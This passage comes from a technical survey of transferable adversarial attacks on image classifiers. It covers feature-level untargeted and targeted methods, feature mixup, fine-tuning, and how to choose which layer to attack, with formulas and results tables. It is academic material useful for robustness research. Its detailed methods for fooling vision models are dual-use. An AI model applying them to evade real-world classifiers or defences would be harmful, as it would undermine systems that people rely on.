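| P2FA | 81.3 | 89.4 | 63.5 | 22.71 |

P2FA takes more than ten times as long as BFA. It performs about as well as BFA on the two ResNet surrogates but nearly 13 points worse on VGG-16, where BFA does better on every victim. As described, BFA's weights are fixed once the I-FGSM run ends, so the one-step argument should apply to it. If taking a single step seriously limited transfer, P2FA should clearly outperform BFA.

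With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the better attack depends on the victim, which the averages don't show. P2FA is 4.5 to 5 points ahead of BFA on ResNet-152, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, but behind on Inception-v3 and all four transformers. The gap is largest on ViT, where P2FA reaches 39.4% and BFA 49.5%. Repeated steps in the surrogate's feature space may therefore do more damage to features that similar networks share, without reaching those that very different networks use. This fits the toy example, but it fits less well with the results for ResNet-152 as the surrogate, where P2FA beats BFA on two of the four transformers.

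The timings also roughly indicate the number of passes. If GI-FGSM uses 10 to 20 gradient computations, each takes 0.03 to 0.05 seconds. BFA then takes as long as about 40 to 80 of these computations, MFAA as long as 35 to 70, and P2FA as long as 400 to 900. The actual counts may differ, since inverting features may use many shorter passes through only the lower layers.

Extra computation probably explains some of the gain over MI-FGSM and GI-FGSM, which need the least computation of the attacks in either table. It doesn't explain BFA's results, since ANDA takes about three quarters as long as BFA and scores 10 to 11 points lower on every surrogate. MFAA takes slightly longer than ANDA and does worse on all three surrogates, so using hidden layers doesn't guarantee an advantage for a similar running time.

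A cleaner test would give every attack the same number of gradients. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) does something similar for attacks that transform the image: it holds the number of transformed copies constant. For P2FA, the most direct test of the one-step argument would keep the inversion the same and vary only the number of feature steps.

The gains also depend on the defence. For examples built on ResNet-50, the six attacks' success rates against adversarially trained victims ranged from 40.9% (GI-FGSM) to 44.8% (BFA and P2FA). Against a denoiser that cleans the image before classification, GI-FGSM succeeded 25.2% of the time, P2FA 67.5% and BFA 77.4%.

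Shaar and colleagues also asked eight people whether images looked original or modified, using 50 images per method. They judged 91.5% of clean images to be original, compared with 19.2% of GI-FGSM images and 11.5% of P2FA images. The study is small, but it suggests that P2FA's changes are at least as noticeable as those of a plain momentum attack, and that most people can see perturbations at the usual budget of 16.

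## Targeted attacks through hidden features

Targeted attacks transfer much less often than untargeted ones. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) built targeted MI-FGSM examples on DenseNet-121 and tested them on ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs that both networks had classified correctly. ResNet-50 misclassified 47.8% of the altered images but assigned only 2.25% to the target class.

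Suppressing the features of the true class, as FIA does, doesn't close this gap because it gives the attacker no destination. Take the three-unit layer with clean activations (4, 4, 1), and suppose the surrogate has three classes:

$$z_{\text{true}} = h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 - h_3, \qquad z_{\text{chosen}} = h_3 - 0.5\,h_1, \qquad z_{\text{other}} = 2 - 0.5\,h_2 + h_3$$

| | Activations | True class | Chosen class | Other class |
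| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | (4, 4, 1) | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Two steps against the true-class weights | (2, 3, 3) | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| A successful targeted example | (1, 6, 3) | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the middle row, the true class loses, but the class that wins is not the chosen one. In the last row, the chosen class wins, and unit 2 has risen from 4 to 6 even though it supports the true class. An attacker who knew only the true-class weights would have lowered that unit's value.

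Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, note that an untargeted attack amounts to a targeted attack on whichever class is easiest to reach. They list two further obstacles to targeted attacks. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the surrogate becomes confident in the chosen class, so the attack stalls. There is also a "restoring effect", which other methods counter by pushing the image away from its original class as well as towards the chosen one.

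### One photograph as the destination

The Activation Attack, from the 2019 paper, takes a photograph $x_t$ of the chosen class and alters the clean image until its activations at one layer come close to the photograph's:

$$\min_{x'} \; \| F_l(x') - F_l(x_t) \|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Sabour and colleagues had already used this kind of objective, but other classifiers rarely assigned the resulting images to the guide's class. Inkawhich and colleagues looked for the layer at which the attack transferred best and replaced the earlier, slower optimiser with ten momentum steps. They also chose the guide photograph from a library of 100 images per class for CIFAR-10, or 20 for ImageNet, taking the one whose activations were furthest from those of the clean image.

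The attack assumes that moving the activations of one layer is enough to change the label, that the two networks learn similar features, and that the classes lie in similar directions from one another in both networks' feature spaces. An untargeted attack does not need the last assumption, because any nearby class will do.

The table compares the Activation Attack at its best layer with targeted MI-FGSM. The victim is always ResNet-50, and the perturbation budget is 0.07 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, or about 18 on the 0 to 255 scale. "Wrong" is the percentage of images the victim misclassified, and "chosen" is the percentage it assigned to the chosen class.

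| Surrogate, dataset | MI-FGSM, wrong | MI-FGSM, chosen | Activation Attack, wrong | Activation Attack, chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 84.1 | 42.5 | 91.5 | 75.1 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 76.2 | 37.7 | 80.8 | 55.6 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 47.8 | 2.3 | 80.6 | 2.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack reaches the chosen class far more often than MI-FGSM does. On ImageNet, it causes many more errors than MI-FGSM, but its targeted success rate is barely above 2%, so it works there mostly as an untargeted attack.

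In the ImageNet test, the attack often seems to fail on the surrogate itself. The victim assigned 2.57% of all images to the chosen class. Among the images that the surrogate assigned to that class, the victim's rate was 8.63%. The surrogate therefore assigned at most 2.57 / 8.63, or about 30%, of all images to the chosen class. For MI-FGSM, both rates are 2.25%, which is consistent with MI-FGSM fooling the surrogate nearly every time.

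Inkawhich and colleagues traced the failure to how the classes lie in the hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, the best layers separated the classes well, with activations pointing in similar directions for images of the same class but not for images of different classes. None of the DenseNet-121 layers they checked on ImageNet separated the classes well, so an image's activations can get close to those of one fire truck photograph without entering the region the network classifies as fire trucks. The distance also counts every activation equally, including those that respond to the street behind the truck. The team suggested aiming at the centre of many examples of the class instead.

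### A classifier for each class and layer

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, went further and trained small networks to recognise a class from a layer's activations. The Feature Distribution Attack shares its usual abbreviation, FDA, with the unrelated Feature Disruptive Attack. It has two stages:

1. Pass ImageNet training images through the surrogate up to layer $l$, keeping the surrogate's parameters fixed. Train a binary classifier on the activations to estimate $p_{l,c}(x)$, the probability that the image belongs to class $c$.
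2. Attach the classifier for the chosen class $t$ to the surrogate's lower layers, and alter the image with ten momentum steps to raise $p_{l,t}$.

The classifier has learned from many photographs which activations vary within the class and which mark it out, whereas the Activation Attack sees one example. Inkawhich and colleagues tested the plain objective, $p_{l,t}(x')$, and two extensions. One also lowers the probability of the true class $y$:

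$$\max_{x'} \; \lambda\, p_{l,t}(x') - (1-\lambda)\, p_{l,y}(x'), \qquad \lambda = 0.8$$

The other adds the relative distance from the clean activations:

$$\max_{x'} \; p_{l,t}(x') + \eta \, \frac{\| F_l(x') - F_l(x) \|_2}{\| F_l(x) \|_2}, \qquad \eta = 10^{-6}$$

The distance term can matter despite its small weight $\eta$ because the attack minimises $-\log p_{l,t}$, whose gradient shrinks in proportion to $1 - p_{l,t}$. Once the classifier is almost certain, the distance term can supply most of the remaining gradient, which the momentum update then rescales to normal size. The term probably takes effect only after the activations look like the chosen class.

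The next table gives results for target classes chosen at random from all 1,000, with a budget of 16. Each cell lists the percentage of wrong answers, then the percentage of answers in the target class.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted MI-FGSM | 45.5, 2.2 | 48.6, 1.4 | 44.3, 2.9 | 46.7, 1.3 |
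| Plain objective | 64.3, 18.1 | 64.9, 15.5 | 56.4, 12.6 | 54.6, 6.9 |
| With true-class term | 91.9, 23.4 | 91.9, 21.7 | 87.3, 15.9 | 85.3, 10.2 |
| With distance term | 81.7, 30.9 | 81.2, 29.0 | 82.6, 24.3 | 78.9, 15.9 |

Penalising the true class produces the most errors, but the distance term produces the chosen class more often. In untargeted tests, distance alone was a strong objective. With a DenseNet-121 surrogate, it did slightly better than any version that used the classifier, and lowering the true class's probability without a distance term often did worse than the momentum attack. The learned class information seems to matter most in targeted attacks.

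The attack's success also depends on the surrogate. In tests with ten classes, the best version made victim models predict the chosen class 34% of the time when the examples were built on DenseNet-121 and 18% when they were built on ResNet-50, but only 2.3% when they were built on VGG-19. Inkawhich and colleagues found that VGG-19's layers separated the classes much less, and that examples built on it disturbed the victims' hidden layers about half as much.

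The main drawback is the size and number of the classifiers. Each has two hidden layers of 200 units and takes the whole feature map as input. For the third stage of ResNet-50, the first layer alone has 200,704 × 200 weights, or about 40 million, more than in all of ResNet-50. Covering all ImageNet classes requires 1,000 such classifiers for every attacked layer, which is why most of the experiments used ten classes. The attacker also needs labelled training images, which FIA and the Intermediate Level Attack do not require.

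### Several layers and the output

An image that resembles the chosen class in a middle layer may stop doing so higher up. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, therefore combined up to five layers and added the surrogate's own output:

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l} \left[ p_{l,t}(x') + \eta \, \frac{\| F_l(x') - F_l(x) \|_2}{\| F_l(x) \|_2} \right] - \gamma \, J(x', t)$$

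$J(x', t)$ is the cross-entropy loss for the chosen class, so the attack is partly output-level when $\gamma > 0$. The classifiers were also changed to small convolutional ones with far fewer weights. The percentages below are the shares of images assigned to the chosen class, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. Each is an average over 75,000 attacks, with five random target classes for each of 15,000 photographs.

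| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | MobileNet-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted MI-FGSM | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| One layer | 19.4 | 13.6 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
| Five layers | 38.6 | 31.0 | 29.7 | 15.1 |
| One layer and output | 40.3 | 24.9 | 42.3 | 13.2 |
| Five layers and output | 57.9 | 43.5 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

Both additions help, and they work best together. To see why, Inkawhich and colleagues tracked the probability of the chosen class through the layers of both networks. When the attack targeted only hidden layers, this probability was high in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last few. Adding the output term kept it high to the end, but made the attack slightly worse at causing errors of any kind. The overall error rate for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

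The DenseNet-121 results are probably a little optimistic. The five layers were chosen one at a time, each being the one that most improved transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and the same set was then used on the other victims. The gains on those victims are also large, so tuning the layers to DenseNet-121 can't account for most of the improvement.

### Surrogates trained on different data

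Transfer experiments usually train the surrogate and the victim on the same images, which a real attacker often can't arrange. Inkawhich and colleagues built two datasets, A and B, with 15 broad classes each. The datasets share ten classes but no images. For example, "bird" includes magpies and juncos in A, and robins and chickadees in B. A third dataset, C, has 20 broad classes. The surrogate was always a ResNet-50 and the victim a DenseNet-121. The table again gives the percentage of images assigned to the chosen class.

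| Surrogate's data → victim's data | Targeted MI-FGSM | One layer | Five layers | Five layers and output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B → B | 21.4 | 60.8 | 75.4 | 78.5 |
| A → B | 11.7 | 45.8 | 61.9 | 63.1 |
| All of ImageNet → B | 3.3 | 21.0 | 45.5 | 36.3 |
| A → all of ImageNet | 0.9 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| C → all of ImageNet | 2.7 | 14.1 | 22.4 | 23.9 |

Removing the shared photographs lowers the five-layer attack's success rate by about 15 points, but it still succeeds most of the time. Transfer is much worse when the surrogate has 15 classes and the victim has 1,000. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the simpler task gives the surrogate coarser features, and the better result for C is consistent with this. The scoring is also strict, since an attack targeting "dog" succeeds only if the victim predicts one of the five breeds in the surrogate's dog class, out of more than 150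 dog classes in ImageNet.

In the third row, the output term lowered success by 9 points, and the same happened when the victim was trained on A. The surrogate's boundaries between 1,000 classes probably help little against a network that distinguishes 15. This is better evidence that the top of the network overfits than most of the untargeted results, because the layers and the update rule stay the same and only the output term changes.

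### How much the number of steps matters

These experiments ran every targeted attack, including the baselines, for ten steps. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) draws on an earlier finding that ten steps are far too few, and uses 300. It also replaces cross-entropy with the logit loss, $-z_t$, whose gradient with respect to the target class's logit stays at −1 instead of shrinking during the attack.

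These changes make output-level attacks much stronger. One baseline, RDI, is a version of DI²-FGSM that shrinks the padded image back to its original size. Combined with momentum and a blur of the pixel gradient, it transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 on 81.3% of images and to MobileNet-v2 on 46.6%. The five-layer attack with the output term had reached 57.9% and 22.9% on the same two models, though with different test images. The Feature Distribution Attack might also improve with more steps, but its tenfold advantage came from comparing it with weak output-level attacks.

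### Clean Feature Mixup

Clean Feature Mixup, by Byun and colleagues, also uses hidden layers. It keeps the whole surrogate and minimises $-z_t$ at the output, whereas an objective such as FIA's replaces everything above layer $l$ with a fixed weighted sum. Clean Feature Mixup changes the hidden activations during the forward pass, which creates interference that the adversarial image has to overcome. The attacker does not have to specify which features matter.

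The attacker first passes a batch of clean images through the surrogate and stores their activations. At later steps, each eligible layer has a 10% chance of mixing them in:

$$h' = (1 - \alpha) \odot h + \alpha \odot h^{c}$$

Here $h$ contains the activations of the image under attack, and $h^c$ contains the stored activations of a random image from the batch. For each channel, $\alpha$ contains a random number between 0 and 0.75. The method can mix features only in the deeper convolutional layers and the fully connected layers, because Byun and colleagues found that mixing large, low-level feature maps could disturb the attack too much.

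The stored activations sometimes come from the image itself, and mixing them in pulls the prediction back towards the true class. In the toy layer, mixing equal parts of the successful activations (1, 6, 3) and the clean ones (4, 4, 1) gives (2.5, 5, 2). The true-class logit is then 3, the chosen-class logit 0.75 and the other 1.5, so the surrogate predicts the true class again. The attack has to find changes that still work after this mixing. Activations from another image usually pull towards that image's class, so they act like a competing targeted attack.

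Mixing also changes the gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h} = (1 - \alpha) \odot \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h'}$$

A channel with $\alpha = 0.7$ passes on only 30% of its gradient at that step, and the upper layers compute the gradient at the mixed activations instead of the adversarial ones. Over many steps, no single channel can dominate the perturbation. FIA varies its gradients only before the attack begins, while mixing varies them throughout the 300 attack steps.

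The formula closely resembles intermediate-level perturbation decay. If the stored activations always come from the image itself and all channels share one ratio, each mix is a decay step with a random strength at a random layer. Byun and colleagues tested this restricted version in an ablation, using a ResNet-50 trained on slightly perturbed images as the surrogate and ten victim models that were hard to fool.

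| Version | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Shuffled clean activations, one ratio per channel | 61.9 |
| Shuffled clean activations, one ratio for the layer | 61.0 |
| The image's own clean activations, one ratio for the layer | 56.3 |
| Other images' current, already altered activations, one ratio per channel | 59.2 |
| Admix, which mixes whole images at the pixels | 37.0 |

Most of the advantage over Admix remains when each image is mixed only with its own clean activations. Shuffling activations between images adds about 5 points, and the random channel ratios add little. Borrowing already altered activations instead of clean ones lowers the result by only about 3 points, so clean activations matter less than the method's name suggests.

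In a shuffled batch of 20, an image gets its own activations back only one time in 20, so most of the interference comes from other images. This mix doesn't seem to need careful tuning, because batches of 5 to 30 gave nearly the same results.

### Feature Tuning Mixup

Clean activations interfere with the attack only by chance. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, add interference that learns to work against the adversarial image:

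$$\min_{x'} \; \max_{u} \; L(x'; u)$$

$L$ is the logit loss for the chosen class, and $u$ is a set of learned perturbations, one for each deeper layer. The image lowers the loss while the perturbations raise it. Solving the inner problem fully at every step would be slow, so the attack takes shortcuts:

1. In the forward pass, add to each layer's activations its perturbation $u_l$, rescaled to 1% of their length.
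2. Pick about 10% of the layers at random and mix in clean activations there, as in Clean Feature Mixup.
3. Backpropagate once to get gradients for both the image and the perturbations.
4. Move the image down its gradient and the perturbations of the picked layers up theirs. The other perturbations keep their values from the previous step.

The perturbations carry over from step to step, so small updates accumulate. Liang and colleagues also run the attack on two copies of the surrogate at once, each with its own interference.

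The table gives targeted success rates after 300 steps with a budget of 16. The convolutional averages cover nine victims and exclude the surrogate, although the published averages include it. The transformer averages cover five victims. ODI paints the image onto a random 3D object and renders the result at each step. The last column gives the time per image with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 → convolutional | ResNet-50 → transformers | Inception-v3 → convolutional | Inception-v3 → transformers | Seconds |
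| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RDI | 44.0 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 1.23 |
| ODI | 66.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 4.38 |
| RDI with Clean Feature Mixup | 72.0 | 21.8 | 32.9 | 8.9 | 1.39 |
| RDI with Feature Tuning Mixup | 75.1 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 11.5 | 1.54 |
| The same on two copies | 77.4 | 29.8 | 46.2 | 15.3 | 2.92 |

Mixing in clean features gives most of the gain and takes almost no extra time. Learned perturbations add another 3 to 5 points. Feature Tuning Mixup with two copies of the surrogate did better than Clean Feature Mixup with five, so the learned perturbations do more than add randomness.

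The interference can also be too strong. If every layer mixes in clean activations at every step, the surrogate classifies only 3.8% of clean images correctly, and the attack fails almost completely. With the learned perturbations alone, the surrogate's accuracy stays at 65.3%.

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the mixing. When Byun and colleagues also built examples on the ResNet-50 trained on slightly perturbed images, RDI alone averaged 29.1% success on the five transformers, more than Clean Feature Mixup achieved from an ordinary ResNet-50. Adding mixing raised the average to 50.7%. Mixing also helped against defences on CIFAR-10, raising success from 14.9% to 59.3% on a group of small networks trained with DVERGE, a method that pushes networks to rely on different features.

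### Fine-tuning a finished example

Liang and colleagues exclude attacks with an intermediate-layer loss from their comparison because they consider such losses hard to use for a chosen class. FIA and NAA measure feature importance for the true label, and the Intermediate Level Attack needs an existing adversarial example. Feature-space fine-tuning avoids both problems by starting from an adversarial example made with an ordinary targeted attack and measuring feature importance for the chosen class as well as the true one.

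As Zeng and colleagues describe it, the method starts from an example $x'$ that a targeted attack has built over 160 steps. The attacker computes two sets of weights at a middle layer, each an aggregate gradient of the kind FIA uses:

$$v = \bar{w}^{\,t}(x') - \beta \, \bar{w}^{\,y}(x), \qquad \beta = 0.2$$

The first set measures, on the adversarial image, how much each activation supports the chosen class $t$. Measuring $\bar{w}^{\,t}$ on the adversarial image makes sense because the clean image may contain little evidence for $t$. The second set measures, on the clean image, how much each activation supports the true class $y$. Ten more steps then increase $v \cdot F_l$, starting from $x'$. The objective has the same form as the Intermediate Level Attack's, but $v$ now points toward the chosen class.

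Zeng and colleagues noticed that the images along these extra steps tend to circle the edge of a flat region of the loss instead of settling in the middle. They therefore average them:

$$x_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{N-i} x_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{N-i}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.8$$

The published formula omits the denominator needed to make the result an average. With ten images, the last gets about 22% of the weight and the first about 3%. Averaging starts after five warm-up steps so that it includes only good examples. The idea of averaging comes from network training, where averaging the parameters from late in a run often gives a model that does better on new data.

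The table compares no fine-tuning, a targeted version of the Intermediate Level Attack, the original fine-tuning and the averaged version. All four start from the logit loss with momentum, random resizing and a blurred gradient. To keep the amount of computation similar, the version without fine-tuning ran for 200 steps. For each surrogate, the table gives each method's targeted success rate averaged over three victim models, with a perturbation budget of 16.

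| Surrogate | No fine-tuning | Intermediate Level Attack | Fine-tuning | Averaged fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 47.0 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 55.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 29.2 | 39.0 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| VGG-16 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 11.3 |

Any fine-tuning at a hidden layer helps. Measuring importance for the two classes adds only 1 to 2 points over using the example's own discrepancy as the guide, which suggests that a good targeted example already contains most of the direction. The averaged version adds another 1 to 4 points, but averaging may not account for the whole gain, because Zeng and colleagues also dropped patches instead of single pixels and smoothed the weights over neighbouring positions, and the comparisons change all three at once.

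Fine-tuning is less reliable when the starting example is already strong. With the adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, the original fine-tuning lowered the success rates of four of the five targeted attacks it was applied to. The logit attack's success rate fell from 78.6% to 76.0%, and averaging raised it to 79.3%.

These papers don't compare fine-tuning and mixing directly, but their results from Inception-v3 allow a rough comparison. Before either method was applied, the success rates on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 were between 2% and 7% in both sets of experiments. Averaged fine-tuning raised them to between 9% and 13%, and Clean Feature Mixup raised them to between 23% and 39%. Mixing was applied over 300 steps and fine-tuning over only a few at the end, so the gap doesn't show that interference works better per step than a feature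 objective. An attacker could also build an example with mixing and then fine-tune it.

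## Which layer to attack

Most feature-level attacks require the attacker to pick a hidden layer first, and a bad pick can make the attack worse than an ordinary output-level one. The method in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, for example, runs MI-FGSM while adding random noise to one hidden layer of the surrogate. The paper tests six layers in each of two surrogates, ResNet-50 and Visformer-S (which combines convolution with attention). The table gives average success rates over seven victims.

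| Surrogate | MI-FGSM, no noise | Noise at the worst layer | Noise at the best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 55.6 | 46.6 | 61.9 |
| Visformer-S | 63.8 | 37.0 | 74.2 |

At the worst layer, the noise lowered the score by 9 points on ResNet-50 and 27 on Visformer-S. The best layer was the first convolution in ResNet-50 and the start of the third stage in Visformer-S. Depth may not explain all of the difference between layers, because the noise had the same strength at all six, while the size of the activations usually varies from layer to layer.

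### Success by depth

Huang and colleagues ran the Intermediate Level Attack on each layer of ResNet-18. It transferred better than I-FGSM from every intermediate layer, and best from the end of the third stage. Later layers were better for fooling ResNet-18 itself, the surrogate. Its accuracy fell to 7.6% when they attacked the third stage and to 1.8% when they attacked the fourth, which fooled it most often. An attacker who chose the layer by how often it fooled the surrogate would therefore pick one too deep for the best transfer.

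The Feature Distribution Attack also transfers best from middle layers. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked 14 depths of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 and 10 depths of VGG-19, numbered from 0 near the input. Victim models predicted the target class most often when the attack used layer 7 of DenseNet-121, layer 8 of ResNet-50 or layer 5 of VGG-19. The way success varied with depth depended on the surrogate and hardly at all on the victim.

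The best depth also depends on the attacker's goal. Attacks on early layers caused many errors but rarely produced the class the attacker chose. Inkawhich and colleagues found that an early disturbance grows as it passes through the network, but not towards any particular class.

The table lists the layers that worked best or that the researchers settled on in three groups of experiments.

| Surrogate | Dataset | Attack | Layer |
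| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Intermediate Level Attack | End of the third of four stages |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | Intermediate Level Attack | Just after the third of four blocks |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | Feature Distribution Attack | End of the third of four blocks |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Feature Distribution Attack | Near the end of the third of four stages |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | FIA | End of the second of four stages |
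| VGG-16 | ImageNet | FIA | End of the third of five groups |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Intermediate Level Attack | Last convolution before the Inception modules |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | FIA | First Inception module |

Middle layers are generally the ones to attack, but they span a wide range. FIA tends to attack earlier layers than the Feature Distribution Attack does, perhaps because an untargeted attack doesn't need features that identify a new class.

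The best layer to attack also depends on the dataset, so an attacker can't safely reuse a layer that worked on another dataset. With the earlier Activation Attack, which copies the activations of one photograph, Inkawhich and colleagues got the best transfer from deep layers of DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, but from early and middle layers of the same architecture on ImageNet.

### The last-peak rule

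Huang and colleagues proposed a way to choose the layer using only the surrogate:

1. Run the baseline attack, such as I-FGSM, to get an adversarial example $x'$.
2. For each candidate layer $m$, run the second stage of the Intermediate Level Attack on that layer. Call the result $x''_m$.
3. At every layer $l$ of the surrogate, measure how much longer the new feature discrepancy is than the baseline's:

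$$r_m(l) = \frac{\| F_l(x''_m) - F_l(x) \|_2}{\| F_l(x') - F_l(x) \|_2}$$

4. Plot $r_m(l)$ against $l$, with one curve for each $m$. Choose the latest layer whose curve still has a peak.

A ratio of 1 means that the second run moved the layer no further than the baseline did. Suppose a surrogate has four candidate layers with the following averages over a batch of images.

| Layer attacked | Ratio at layer 1 | Ratio at layer 2 | Ratio at layer 3 | Ratio at layer 4 |
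| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | **2.2** | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | **2.0** | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | **1.8** | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Attacking layer 1, 2 or 3 produces a peak at that layer, while attacking layer 4 doesn't, so the rule selects layer 3. Huang and colleagues interpret a peak as a sign that the disturbance at that layer could be increased beyond what I-FGSM achieved. I-FGSM presumably couldn't have found the larger disturbance by following the surrogate's loss. A missing peak suggests that I-FGSM had already disturbed the layer as much as possible.

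They tested the rule on four CIFAR-10 networks, with I-FGSM as the baseline. The last three columns of the table give the three victims' average accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers are better for the attacker. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Surrogate | Layer from the rule | Best layer on the victims | I-FGSM alone | Second run, rule's layer | Second run, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
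| ResNet-18 | 4 | 4 | 49.6 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| SENet-18 | 4 | 4 | 41.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6 | 6 | 45.3 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 9 | 3 | 53.5 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

The rule found the best layer for three of the four surrogates. On GoogLeNet it chose a layer six away from the best one, but this lost only about 1 point of a gain of more than 20. With momentum in the baseline, the chosen and best layers were the same as in the table, and the largest loss on any victim was again 1.3 points.

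The largest loss in any of their tests was 7.3 points, from GoogLeNet to DenseNet-121 with the Carlini-Wagner attack as the baseline. That number means little because the sample was probably small. Every percentage in the Carlini-Wagner tests is a multiple of 1/96, which suggests they used only 96 images, so the loss would be a difference of seven images.

The layer to attack also depends on the baseline. With FGSM, which takes a single step, Huang and colleagues used the logits of ResNet-18 instead of the third stage. This is consistent with the idea that the attacked layer needs room for further change, since a one-step attack leaves plenty of it even at the top of the network. An attacker who changes the baseline should therefore choose the layer again using the same procedure.

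The rule has no numerical threshold for a peak, so someone has to judge the curves by eye. The evidence for it comes from four convolutional networks on small images, and the ImageNet comparison with TAP and DI²-FGSM didn't use the rule.

### Three factors behind the peak

Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall of transfer with depth through three factors. The first is the quality of the guide. They define the best transfer direction for an image as the perturbation within the budget that fools the most networks in a large set $M$:

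$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{m \in M} \mathbb{1}\big[ m(x') \ne m(x) \big], \qquad \mathrm{BTD}_x = \frac{x^* - x}{\| x^* - x \|}$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if network $m$'s prediction changes and 0 otherwise. They estimated this direction by building a perturbation against all four CIFAR-10 networks, then measured the angle between its effect on each layer and that of the I-FGSM perturbation. The angle shrank with depth, so I-FGSM approximates this direction better at later layers.

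This would explain why replacing the I-FGSM guide with the perturbation against all four networks improved transfer a lot from early layers but only a little from late ones.

The angles alone are weaker evidence because the four networks include the surrogate. Two perturbations that both fool the surrogate will usually both lower its true-class score relative to another class, so they will look somewhat aligned at the logits even if they affect other networks very differently.

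The second factor is how close to linear the network is between the attacked layer and the output. The projection loss treats the boundary between classes as a flat surface perpendicular to the guide. This approximation improves with depth because fewer nonlinear operations separate later layers from the output.

The third factor is that the last layers are too linear. If the logits are a linear function of a layer's activations $a$, so that $z = Wa + b$, the surrogate's boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is exactly the flat surface

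$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot a + b_i - b_j = 0$$

where $w_i$ is the row of $W$ for class $i$. Other networks have no reason to share this flat boundary. Huang and colleagues consider the boundary that a majority vote of many networks would draw. At most layers, they expect this boundary to be smoother than the surrogate's, but at the last layers it is probably more curved. An attack there fits the surrogate's flat boundary well and the other networks' boundaries badly.

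To test the third factor, they added three linear layers before the last layer of ResNet-18, once with activation functions after them and once without. Without activations, the added layers are equivalent to a single matrix, $W_3 W_2 W_1$, so the top of the network stays linear. With activations, transfer fell less steeply in the late layers but was worse in earlier ones. Both results fit the explanation, since the extra nonlinearity should weaken the third factor and strengthen the second.

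The test is limited because the two versions are different trained networks and may have learned different features. Huang and colleagues say only that extreme linearity is associated with poor transfer. The theory is also flexible, because linearity helps up to some depth and hurts beyond it, and the theory doesn't specify where the change occurs. It most easily explains a curve of transfer against depth that has a single peak, but GoogLeNet's layers 3 and 9, one near the bottom of the network and the other near the top, were almost equally good to attack.

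### Class separation and agreement with the output

In the FIA paper, Wang and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that early layers have not yet learned the concepts of the classes, while late layers process them in ways specific to the network. They take the idea from Inkawhich and colleagues, who propose that targeted success peaks at the layer where features change from describing the data to being specific to one network.

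Their evidence includes a measure of how well the features at a layer agree with the surrogate's output. Each layer has one small classifier $g_{l,c}$ for each of ten classes. Inkawhich and colleagues turn the ten classifier scores into probabilities, do the same with the surrogate's logits for those classes, and compute

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big( \mathrm{softmax}\big( [\, g_{l,c}(F_l(x)) \,]_c \big) \;\Big\|\; \mathrm{softmax}\big( [\, z_c(x) \,]_c \big) \Big)$$

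The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. The divergence was averaged over 500 images. In all three surrogates, agreement was low in early layers and began to rise sharply just after the layer that transferred best.

They also measured class separation by counting the small attack steps needed to make a layer's classifier 99.9% confident. The separation is the average number of steps to reach another class minus the average number to reach a confident region of the image's own class. DenseNet-121, the best surrogate, generally had the most separation, while VGG-19 had weak separation. Class separation therefore helps explain which surrogate works best, but it is less precise about which layer to attack.

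In the earlier work on the Activation Attack, the best layers to attack on CIFAR-10 separated the classes well, but the layer with the largest separation was not always the best.

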